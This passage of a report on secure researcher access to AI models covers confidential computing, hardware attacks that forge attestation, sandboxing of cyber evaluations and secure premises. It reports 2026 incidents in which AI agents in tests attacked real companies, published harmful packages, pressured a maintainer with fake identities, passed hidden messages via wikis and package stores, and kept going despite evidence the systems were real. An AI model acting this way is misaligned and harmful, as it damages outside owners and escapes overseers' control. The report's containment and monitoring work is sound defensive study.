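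A thief sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) needs about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, or about 93 days at one megabit per second. The table compares this with other files, using the activation sizes worked out earlier.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Activations from all 60 layers | 9.8 TB | 22 hours | 2.5 years |
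| Activations from one layer | 164 GB | 22 minutes | 15 days |
| Trained probes for all 60 layers | 1 MB | Under a second | 8 seconds |
| 10,000 short test questions | 10 MB | Under a second | 80 seconds |

Transferring out the full set of activations would take even longer than transferring the weights, so the analysis has to run beside the model, as in the earlier interpretability example. Thiergart and colleagues likewise place interpretability work inside an isolated "weight enclave" and recommend that developers process outputs there before releasing them. They state that this assumes the outputs are much smaller than the weights. Where that isn't true, the developer needs some other control.

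A speed limit alone can let too much data out. At one megabit per second, a 90-day project could send out 972 GB, almost the whole model. Compression makes this worse. Brown and colleagues compressed a model to 1.15 bits per weight with little loss of accuracy. At that rate, a trillion weights would take up 144 GB and could be sent out in 13 days. Their main test used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, but they also found signs that larger models are easier to compress.

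The developer should therefore limit the total amount of data a project can transfer out, as well as the transfer speed. An allowance of 10 GB for the whole project would cover ten thousand sets of probes but only 7% of the compressed model. However, a thief who stole the logins of 15 such projects could combine their allowances to take the whole 144 GB model.

Egress limits don't protect small amounts of confidential data. Someone could copy a researcher's 10,000 test questions off a machine within minutes despite the limit, and if the questions are on the developer's machine, the developer can read them there without transferring them.

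### How confidential computing works

NVIDIA's version of confidential computing combines a GPU with a processor that has matching features, usually Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, NVIDIA's own description of the system, sets out most of the process:

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU erases its memory and closes the side routes to a tenant's data, including those through the server's management controller.
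2. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine. It encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never receive.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret key and encrypt everything that passes between them. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory, so the virtual machine leaves encrypted data in an unprotected area, from which the GPU copies and decrypts it. The encryption changes with each message, so the same data looks different every time it crosses the link.
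4. The GPU and the processor each produce an attestation report, a signed statement of what the chip is and what software it is running. The GPU's signature traces back to a private key fused into the chip at the factory. Whoever asks for the report supplies a fresh random number for the GPU to include, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. NVIDIA runs a service that checks the signature and compares the report with approved firmware.
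5. The owners of the weights and the research data check both reports. If the chips are genuine and the software is what they agreed to, they release the keys to their encrypted files, and the virtual machine loads them.

Attestation proves which software is running, but someone still has to read that software to know whether it is safe. Encryption protects the program from the machine's operator, but if the researcher's code runs in the same virtual machine as the model, it may be able to read the weights and send them out. A developer that uses confidential computing therefore still needs to restrict the researcher's code and limit what data can leave the machine.

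Confidential mode also rules out some research. Nertney explains that the GPU turns off its performance counters to prevent leaks. A separate developer mode turns them back on but removes that protection. A team studying performance counters will need that mode or an ordinary machine.

### What it costs in speed

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to 40%. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a modest slowdown on the H100, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a much larger one. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on a server of eight B200s with the protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, but they published unfavourable results as well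 as favourable ones.

| Hardware and task | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H100, running language models | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100, running two models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 17.7% and 21.1% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
| B200, running models on tuned software | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, running models on standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
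| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU does its arithmetic as fast as before. The extra time is spent on communication between GPUs and between the GPU and the processor. Each instruction sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. Tuned software avoids most of this delay by recording a sequence of instructions and sending it as one. In a synthetic test that imitated a model writing text, recording the sequence cut the penalty to 4%, while sending each instruction separately made the job take 2.4 times as long.

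This matters for interpretability because the researcher's code often interrupts the model between layers, which makes it hard to record the sequence in advance. A two-week experiment slowed by a factor of 2.4 would take nearly five weeks. Larger batches of text should reduce the slowdown, since each instruction then does more work. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a large slowdown for small inputs on the H200, which shrinks as the inputs grow. An hour of testing on a rented confidential GPU would give a better estimate for a particular study than any figure in the table.

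Transfer speed also depends on the size of the blocks in which the code copies activations. One B200 can send large blocks to the processor at nearly 10 GB per second, so 9.8 TB takes about 17 minutes. With 4 KB blocks, the speed falls to 0.13 GB per second and the same transfer takes 21 hours.

Researchers should also try to fit the model in one server. Confidential mode blocks the direct network transfers that GPUs in different servers normally use, and sending the data through the CPUs instead is slow. The trillion-parameter model that needed two H100 servers fits in one server with eight B200s.

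### Hiding the researcher's tests from the host

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model and an outside evaluator has a set of unpublished questions. They agree on a short program that loads the model, asks the questions, marks the answers and prints a score. Each side reads the program and records its measurement, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The developer encrypts the weights, the evaluator encrypts the questions, and each releases its key only to a virtual machine whose attestation report contains that fingerprint. If everything works, both get the score without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the weights.

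OpenMined has piloted an evaluation of this kind with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using a public model and public questions in place of private ones. The pilot showed that the procedure can work, but not that it would run smoothly with a frontier model.

The evaluator should also require a fingerprint of the weights, because otherwise the developer could supply a better-behaved model than the one it plans to release. The program's error messages and logs must not contain any questions. The developer can still see how long the run takes and how much data moves, and may be able to estimate the number and length of the questions from this.

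The developer can reasonably object that it normally scans prompts for misuse and can't do so in a private session. An evaluator using a stolen identity could extract instructions for a weapon. One compromise is to run the developer's filter inside the virtual machine, where it can stop the session without revealing the prompt that triggered it. The two sides would need to agree in advance which topics the filter should ignore, since a test of dangerous capabilities would otherwise trigger it.

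In this arrangement, the developer may own the server, so the evaluator's data stays secret only if the hardware can prevent the developer from reading it.

### Three attacks on protected memory

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that work by placing an interposer between a memory module and its socket. Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues built Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap, then extended it to newer machines as TEE.fail. In the table, SGX is an older Intel feature that protects part of a program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine.

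| Attack | Cost | Machines | What it broke | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Read and changed data protected by SGX; let a tampered AMD virtual machine pass attestation | Physical access to fit the device, and control of the system software |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Extracted an SGX attestation key | Physical access with equipment attached, and control of the system software |
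| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Extracted Intel keys that vouch for both SGX and TDX; extracted signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine | The same as WireTap |

The attacks exploit a shortcut in how these processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The link to the GPU doesn't have this weakness, because its encryption changes with each message. Intel's older consumer chips also varied the encryption with each write, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave that up when it raised the amount of memory it could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has told them that it can't fix existing processors with an update. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

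TEE.fail also defeated attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs without breaking a GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the confidential virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU. The GPU's protection therefore depends on the processor's. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report that described an ordinary, unprotected program as a confidential virtual machine. They paired it with a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer, and the software they tested accepted both. A developer that relied on those reports would have released its weights to a machine whose operator could read them.

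The attack is more serious than the need for physical access suggests, because the attacker doesn't have to enter the victim's data centre. They can take a key from their own server and use it to pose as a safe place to send secrets.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same view, according to Chuang and colleagues. The position is defensible for a processor designed for a guarded data centre, but it is harder to reconcile with NVIDIA's aims for the H100. Nertney listed as a goal that interposers on the memory connections "cannot leak data or code", and excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. Few people would call Chuang and colleagues' device sophisticated, since they built it from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, at a cost far below the $170,000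 quoted in earlier research.

None of the three attacks works purely over a network, so confidential computing can still stop an intruder who takes over the host's operating system remotely, or a curious administrator who never enters the machine room.

### What rack-scale encryption adds

NVIDIA says that its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack extends confidential computing across all its processors, its 72 accelerators and the NVLink connections between them. This addresses a gap for the largest models, which are split over many accelerators that constantly send activations to one another. Without encryption, someone who tapped the connections could read those activations.

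The rack uses NVIDIA's Vera processors instead of Intel's or AMD's, so the TEE.fail results don't automatically apply to it, but they don't show that it is safe either. A test would have to establish whether Vera's memory encryption also produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, and whether an attacker can still combine attestation reports from different machines. No independent team appears to have published such a test.

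Asad and Grunseid tested encrypted NVLink on the previous generation, Blackwell, but measured only its speed and assumed it was secure. Thiergart and colleagues found that Blackwell's protection still depends on the processor beside it. Until someone outside NVIDIA has attacked the new rack and reported the results, a developer should plan as if a person with physical access could get past the encryption.

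### Who holds the machine

An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a chip is. Sakurai proposes that each organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor it owns. Before releasing a key, the user checks that the organisation has certified the processor in the report. In Sakurai's tests this added about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of machines, and its members verify some of them in person.

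These schemes would make it much harder to pass off a server in a garage as one in a reputable data centre, but they don't protect against the organisation that runs it. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, and leaves the organisation responsible for ensuring this.

The protection that remote access offers depends on who has custody of the server. If the developer has it, the weights are as secure as the developer's building. The evaluator's questions are safe from an employee with an administrator's password, but not from a company willing to physically open the server. If the evaluator's university has the server, the questions are safer, but the developer has to rely on the university's physical security and technicians to protect its weights.

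When the developer and the evaluator both have secrets to protect, the best custodian is usually a third party with no stake in the result, such as a cloud provider that neither of them owns. They should ask it who can enter the machine room, whether anyone works there alone and whether it records each time someone opens a server. If the developer refuses to let an unreleased model leave its premises, the evaluator can use only half of the unpublished questions in the first test and keep the rest off the developer's machines. If a later version of the model does much better on the questions already used than on those held back, the developer may have seen the first set.

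## Keeping experiments from reaching outside systems

The controls described so far protect machines, weights and research data from people. An experiment can also cause harm by itself if it runs an AI agent, a model that uses software tools and takes many steps without a person approving each one. If the hardware has a network connection, the agent may act on computers whose owners don't know about the study.

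The danger is greatest in cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack. In a common format, the capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Evaluators run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They often turn off the filters that block hacking in the public version of the model to measure what it could do without them, so the sandbox becomes the main protection for outside systems.

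### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from four AI companies attacked real systems during tests. In four of the six cases below, the test environment belonged to Irregular, a firm that tests models for the large developers. The details come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI (2026), the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), and the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. For Meta and Google, they come from press reports that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected.

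| Whose models | Who ran the environment | What the network allowed | How the case came to light | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | Open internet, though Anthropic expected none | Anthropic searched its old transcripts | Both companies, after a misunderstanding between them |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Open internet, though OpenAI expected none | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | OpenAI blames a misconfigured test environment |
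| Meta | Irregular | Open internet by mistake | Meta confirmed a press report on 5 August | Meta blames Irregular's configuration |
| Google | Irregular | Enough access to reach three real companies | Google knew in July and confirmed it in September, after a newspaper asked | Unclear |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | Open internet, on purpose | AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving | AISI, which chose the settings |
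| OpenAI | OpenAI | No direct internet access, but a link to a software package server | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | OpenAI |

Nobody noticed the Anthropic cases for months. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July. The review found three incidents across six runs. In one, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything.

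The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that has agreed to investigate. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read a random 1% of those transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

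It is still unclear why Irregular's environment had internet access. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a misconfiguration. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who says the sandbox had internet access for realism and the companies hadn't fully agreed on how the tests should run. If that is right, checking the firewall against Irregular's own plan would have found nothing wrong, because the fault would have been in the agreement between the companies.

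AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

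That figure is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

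The Hugging Face attack started on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages, used it to reach the internet, and took evaluation answers from Hugging Face's database.

### Why the model can't be the safeguard

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because its prompts had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. It later reran the harmful-package incident from several points partway through, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open network.

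In a simulated exercise that had no solution within its stated limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so in about 30%, which is still too often for a host to rely on them. Google's model ended each of its three intrusions after determining that the company was real, but it had already broken in by then.

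### How the incidents changed access

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause, but outside evaluators had to wait longer. On 31 August, Reuters reported that external testing had resumed after a pause of "several weeks", or at most 39 days. A team with a 90-day project could have lost more than a third of its time.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests and didn't plan to restore it until it had a new way to contain them.

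Anthropic had largely relied on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several more. By default the sandbox has no internet access, and the evaluator verifies this before each evaluation. The evaluator also checks that the task is solvable, states the limits in the prompt, and monitors the run live. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its limits.

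These conditions apply to partners who run cyber evaluations with their own tools or sandboxes. They don't apply to customers using models with the normal safeguards, or to someone studying the internals of an open model on a university cluster.

### Setting up a contained run

Suppose a university lends a bare-metal server to two outside researchers who want to test whether an open model can break into a small practice network. The researchers and the university can prepare the run in this order.

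The first decision is whether the agent needs the internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. This argument is fair for a test of how well an agent gathers public information about a company, but weaker when the agent mainly needs to download tools, as in AISI's evaluation, because the host can supply those in advance. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. The university's researchers have no such justification, since everything they want to measure happens on the practice network.

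A study that does need outside sites can send its traffic through a monitored gateway that lets the agent contact only the addresses on an allowlist. The researchers should check whether each listed site lets visitors post or upload. AISI's agents did much of their damage through GitHub, and Willison describes OpenAI agents that exchanged thousands of messages by editing public wikis. If possible, the gateway should let the agent read pages but not submit anything.

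The university then blocks all outgoing traffic by default. It sets this rule on a firewall outside the server, because the researchers have administrator rights on the server and an agent running there might obtain them. The firewall lets the researchers log in from outside but doesn't let the server open connections of its own. The university copies the results out for the researchers.

An open model runs on the server and needs no outside connection. A closed model often stays on its developer's servers, so the agent must send it requests over the network. Anthropic's conditions allow that one connection but require the evaluator to store the access key outside the sandbox. A small relay can do this by adding the key to each request after the request leaves the sandbox, so the agent never sees the key. Human attackers also target such keys. In March 2026 attackers stole one from METR and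 used a substantial amount of credit, although the key gave access only to public models (METR, 2026).

The researchers also need local copies of any software packages the agent may install. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's package server fetched files from the internet on request, so it had a connection that the agents could exploit. The university can instead download the packages beforehand, scan them, and put them on a server with no outside connection. That server should be read-only so that agents can't use it to pass messages. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that agents in separate sandboxes had used a shared package store to leave each other instructions.

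A local copy will probably lack something the agent asks for, and agents that can't complete a task often look for another way, which makes them more likely to go outside the exercise's limits. The researchers should therefore solve the exercise themselves on the finished network, using only the packages supplied. They should also make sure that no fictional company shares its name with a real website. Irregular had checked for this and missed one. Web addresses ending in ".test" avoid this problem because they are reserved and can't belong to anyone, but they also make it obvious to the agent that the exercise is artificial.

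### Testing the isolation

Before loading the model, the researchers run a script that tries to contact an outside server belonging to the university. Every attempt should fail and appear in the firewall's log. They run it on every machine the agent could reach, including the practice targets. In Anthropic's July cases, the internet connection was on machines that the models accessed during the exercise, so a check from only the agent's starting point might have missed it.

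After that, Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses too, first by examining the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person supervises closely, internet access stays off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

Evaluators may not have time for all this. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. The script takes minutes and should run before every evaluation, since a routine network change can open a new path. The escape test takes longer, but the researchers can do most of it before the evaluation period begins.

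The prompt should also state the limits of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends telling the model "You should not access the internet" rather than telling it that it has no access. If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. When Anthropic's researchers added clues to one incident that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 continued much less often. Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that an instruction may not be enough for every model.

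### Watching the run

AISI noticed its incident on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A monitor following the evaluation itself could have caught the behaviour sooner, but nobody had built one. AISI and Anthropic have both since added one.

Monitoring a cyber evaluation is difficult because the agent is supposed to behave like an attacker. According to Irregular, existing tools flag most of the agents' legitimate moves. The real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

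The university has an easier task because its practice network allows no outbound connections. Any attempt to contact an outside address is a reason to end the run, even if the agent's other actions look ordinary. Software that automatically checks for updates would set off false alarms, so the researchers should find it and turn it off during rehearsals.

The monitor should track the agent's actions and network traffic as well as its written reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors can block an action before it happens, and in the company's own tests they caught such behaviour reliably.

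### Who can stop it and who must be told

On 16 October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for such incidents, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies recommend a shutdown policy that covers monitor failures and tampering as well as misbehaviour by the agent. An operator should therefore have a plan for stopping a run it can no longer monitor.

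In the university's case, the monitor should be able to end a run automatically, and either researcher or the staff member on duty should be able to cut the network without asking anyone. They should disconnect the machines before investigating, and keep the logs and the test environment for the investigation. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and the agencies recommend first checking that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown controls all work, and getting senior leadership to accept the risk.

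Those to notify after an incident include the host, the model's developer, the owner of any affected system and any online service the agent misused. Telling affected owners is most urgent, because they may not know that anything has happened and may need to replace stolen passwords. Anthropic notified affected owners three days after identifying its first three incidents. AISI contained its incident on 28 July but, according to OpenAI, didn't tell the company until 3 August. A written agreement could require an immediate call to the host and a call to affected owners within 24 hours, even if the facts are incomplete. For comparison, a US Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

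The agencies also encourage organisations to report near-misses and, where appropriate, to inform the public early. Google decided that its cases didn't warrant public disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped. That policy would keep other evaluators from learning about a fault that might affect them too, particularly when several companies use the same testing firm.

A host should ask in advance how much an evaluator will disclose. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined in August to say whether its problem had affected other clients. The company's later account did not give a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that the account contained nothing an outside reader could prove false (*Irregular faces criticism over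 ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Irregular says it notified the affected parties.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests a useful contract term that requires the evaluator to record the exact configuration of each run. If the evaluator discovers a fault three months later, it can then tell the client which runs the fault affected. The university should keep the same record for its own server.

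The contract also needs to specify who pays for any damage, because terms like Isambard-AI's make the researchers' institution responsible for the agent's actions. The incidents could raise questions under computer-misuse and data-protection law. In August it was unclear whether any authority had opened an investigation.

### An isolated network on site

The university could run the same experiment on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, and have the researchers work on site. The evaluators' accounts don't compare this with remote isolation, so the entries below are inferred from how the two arrangements work.

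| | Isolated on-site network | Remote isolation |
|---|---|---|
| What it prevents | The agent reaching the internet, even if a firewall rule is wrong; remote use of a stolen login | The agent reaching the internet, if the firewall is correctly set and has no exploitable flaw |
| What can still go wrong | The agent damages other machines on the network; someone connects a phone or laptop to it | The agent finds a forgotten exit or misuses a permitted service |
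| Cost in realism | No live websites or outside services | Few outside services, though the host can permit some through a gateway |
| Cost in convenience | Travel, and staff must bring in all software by hand; a closed model's weights must be on site | Repeated checks of the network, but researchers can work from anywhere |

The on-site network's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on software to block traffic. An agent that can find unknown flaws, as OpenAI's did, might get through a correctly configured gateway. A physically separate network is therefore worth the trouble when evaluators test the most capable hacking models with the safeguards turned off. For the university's open model, remote isolation should be enough if its capabilities are modest and the checks succeed.

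Working on site doesn't provide this protection by itself, since the servers are often elsewhere and may be connected to the internet. OpenAI was using its own systems when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and AISI was using its own research environment. Moving Irregular's testers into Anthropic's office would not have closed the connection on Irregular's machines. Even a supposedly air-gapped on-site network needs the same script on every machine, because someone may have added a second network cable or left a wireless card on.

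A researcher in the room can unplug a cable if the remote controls fail. Being there would have made little difference in AISI's case, because the agents had already been active for three days when the alert came, and staff then stopped every run within an hour.

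## Hosting researchers at a developer's premises

A developer can show visitors material it would never send over a network, such as its training code and the records of an unreleased model's training, and can introduce them to the engineers who can explain both. Visitors doing this kind of on-site work never touch the servers.

Visiting researchers also leave with whatever they learned on site. This worries developers, and most of their disputes with outside evaluators in 2026 began with that concern.

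### Four ways to seat a visitor

The strictest arrangement is a secure reading room, which intelligence agencies call a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility). In a forum post, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, proposed that AI developers use such rooms for outside audits. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings at the door. The room blocks sound and radio signals, staff inspect it for hidden devices, and armed guards protect it. The developer can then give visitors full access to the weights inside the room, because getting data out is very hard.

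The proposal responds to two problems. An interface that returns only outputs is too shallow for a good audit, and a copy of the weights can leak, as LLaMA and the Mistral model did. Volkov and colleagues concede that neither leak came from an audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes a similar argument and discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards for deeper access. On-site work is a physical safeguard, but it still needs a legal one because visitors can repeat what they remember.

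Volkov and colleagues believe that reading rooms would be worth their cost if developers put them in AI hubs and universities, but they leave the analysis for later. They ask in a footnote, without answering, whether working in such a room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20%, by a factor of two or by a factor of ten. A four-week study would then take five, eight or 40 weeks, and no evaluator could accept 40 weeks before a model's release. A host could get a rough answer in a few days by having people do the same task, such as training a probe on an open model, in the room and in an ordinary office.

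A terminal on an isolated company network is somewhat less restrictive. The visitor works in a normal office, on a machine that connects only to the developer's research systems. They can write code and read results but can't send a file to anyone outside. They can still photograph the screen unless someone collects their phone.

A researcher hosted like an employee gets a desk, a badge, an account, and access to the company's code and internal chat. This arrangement suits open-ended investigation best, because the researcher can come across things they didn't know to ask for. For the same reason, it is the hardest to secure.

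The fourth arrangement is a locked-down laptop that the researcher uses elsewhere. Volkov and colleagues describe a machine with no USB, printer or external display connection, whose minimal operating system does little except check the user's identity and open a tunnel to the developer's research system. The developer can watch for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely. This is a form of remote access, but it restricts copying in much the same way as an office terminal. Its weakness is that other people in the room might see the screen.

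Volkov and colleagues call a screen and keyboard "human-bandwidth" access. By a rough calculation, someone who photographed a new 5,000-character screen every two seconds could capture 10,000 short test questions, about 10 MB, in just over an hour, but would need nearly 13 years to capture a terabyte of weights. Displaying the data as dense barcodes and filming them would be faster. At 3 KB per code and ten codes a second, the trillion-parameter model that compressed to 144 GB in the earlier example would take 56 days of continuous filming. This would be conspicuous in an office but quite feasible at home. Taking phones away at the door therefore protects small secrets far more than it protects weights.

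### What the SL5 draft requires

The most detailed plan for such premises is the draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. It aims to give developers the option, by 2028 or 2029, of keeping out operations at OC5, the top level of RAND's scale. The draft acknowledges contributions from security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic, without implying that they endorse it. Current practice is a long way from meeting the standard, and some of the accelerator features it calls for don't exist yet.

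The draft divides a developer's premises and network into areas with different rules. The table's last column is an inference about what a visiting researcher could do in each area.

| Area | What it contains | What a visitor could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Black Zone | Rooms with no network path to protected information | Send email, call colleagues, look things up |
| SL5 Network, inside Red Zones | Research code and experiments, with no connection to any outside network | Write code, try it on less sensitive models, query the protected model |
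| Weight Enclave, an isolated part of that network | The protected weights and the programs that need them | Have approved code run beside the model |

A Red Zone is a physically hardened space built to the rules the US government uses for its own secure rooms. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and power conditioning prevents anyone from inferring activity from the power line. The draft bans cameras, microphones, video conferencing and wireless devices, so all machines use wired connections.

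Programs that use the weights directly, including those for interpretability, must run in a Weight Enclave, which occupies a single building. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, and the draft prohibits interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types a line, sees the result and types the next.

Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so the cap holds even if an attacker defeats every other control undetected. The developer sets the cap according to the size of the model. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's "thinking tokens", the written reasoning it produces before an answer. Outside evaluators often want that reasoning, and it is small compared with the weights. Ten thousand transcripts of 20,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, come to 800 MB, which would cross a one-megabit-per-second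 link in under two hours. A developer with a cap of that order couldn't plausibly cite bandwidth as a reason to withhold the reasoning.

The network can extend to offices in other cities, and the draft gives San Francisco as an example. Each office must meet the same physical rules as the main site, and its link to that site must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers. A developer could build a Red Zone in London where British researchers work on a model in Texas. The researchers couldn't use a locked-down laptop at home, because any machine that can reach protected information has to be inside a Red Zone.

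### A visitor's day under those rules

Suppose an outside researcher wants to find out which internal features of an unreleased model respond to jailbreak prompts. She has written 5,000 prompts and has six weeks.

Some time before she arrives, a visiting researcher fills in a long background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The draft sorts people into five sensitivity levels and requires interviews for the top two. From level three up, access agreements restrict secondary employment, which is awkward for someone whose main employer is another organisation. The developer would probably assign her a low level and have someone escort her.

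A visiting researcher's prompts also need clearance. The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area and screen it for content designed to attack AI systems, such as jailbreak attempts. A working filter would therefore quarantine most of her test set until a person had reviewed it. She should send the prompts well ahead, and she can't expect to keep them secret from the developer.

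On the first morning, the visiting researcher leaves her phone outside and enters through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, designed to stop anyone from following her in. Only people at level five may enter a Red Zone without an escort, so a level-five employee stays with her all day. Someone also logs what she does.

A visiting researcher writes her analysis code at a terminal on the wider network and tries it on a smaller model. To run it on the protected model, she submits it for testing and signing. If that takes a day, she gets about 30 attempts in a six-week visit, whereas working interactively she might make 30 small changes in a morning. The delay would hardly matter to a researcher who arrives with a finished program, but one who is still exploring would spend most of the visit waiting.

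A visiting researcher has to go back through the vestibule to a Black Zone to check a paper online or call a colleague. Her notes stay behind when she leaves in the evening. The network she works on has no outside connection, so someone at the company has to review her results and carry them out.

Escorting also takes up a lot of the host's staff time. The draft requires two authorised people in a Red Zone at all times. If visitors don't count towards the two, a team of outsiders sharing one room for four months would take up eight months of work by the company's most trusted employees. Companies might shorten visits or limit them to office hours in response.

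### Why evaluators wanted to come inside

Until recently, most outside evaluators worked remotely on a nearly finished model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June through an interface, with access to the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. The group worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

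Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what external testers miss when they can only test a finished model remotely. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the model that will replace it. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that remote testers can't see, such as whether monitors cover every place the model runs. Apollo Research adds that tests of the final model couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

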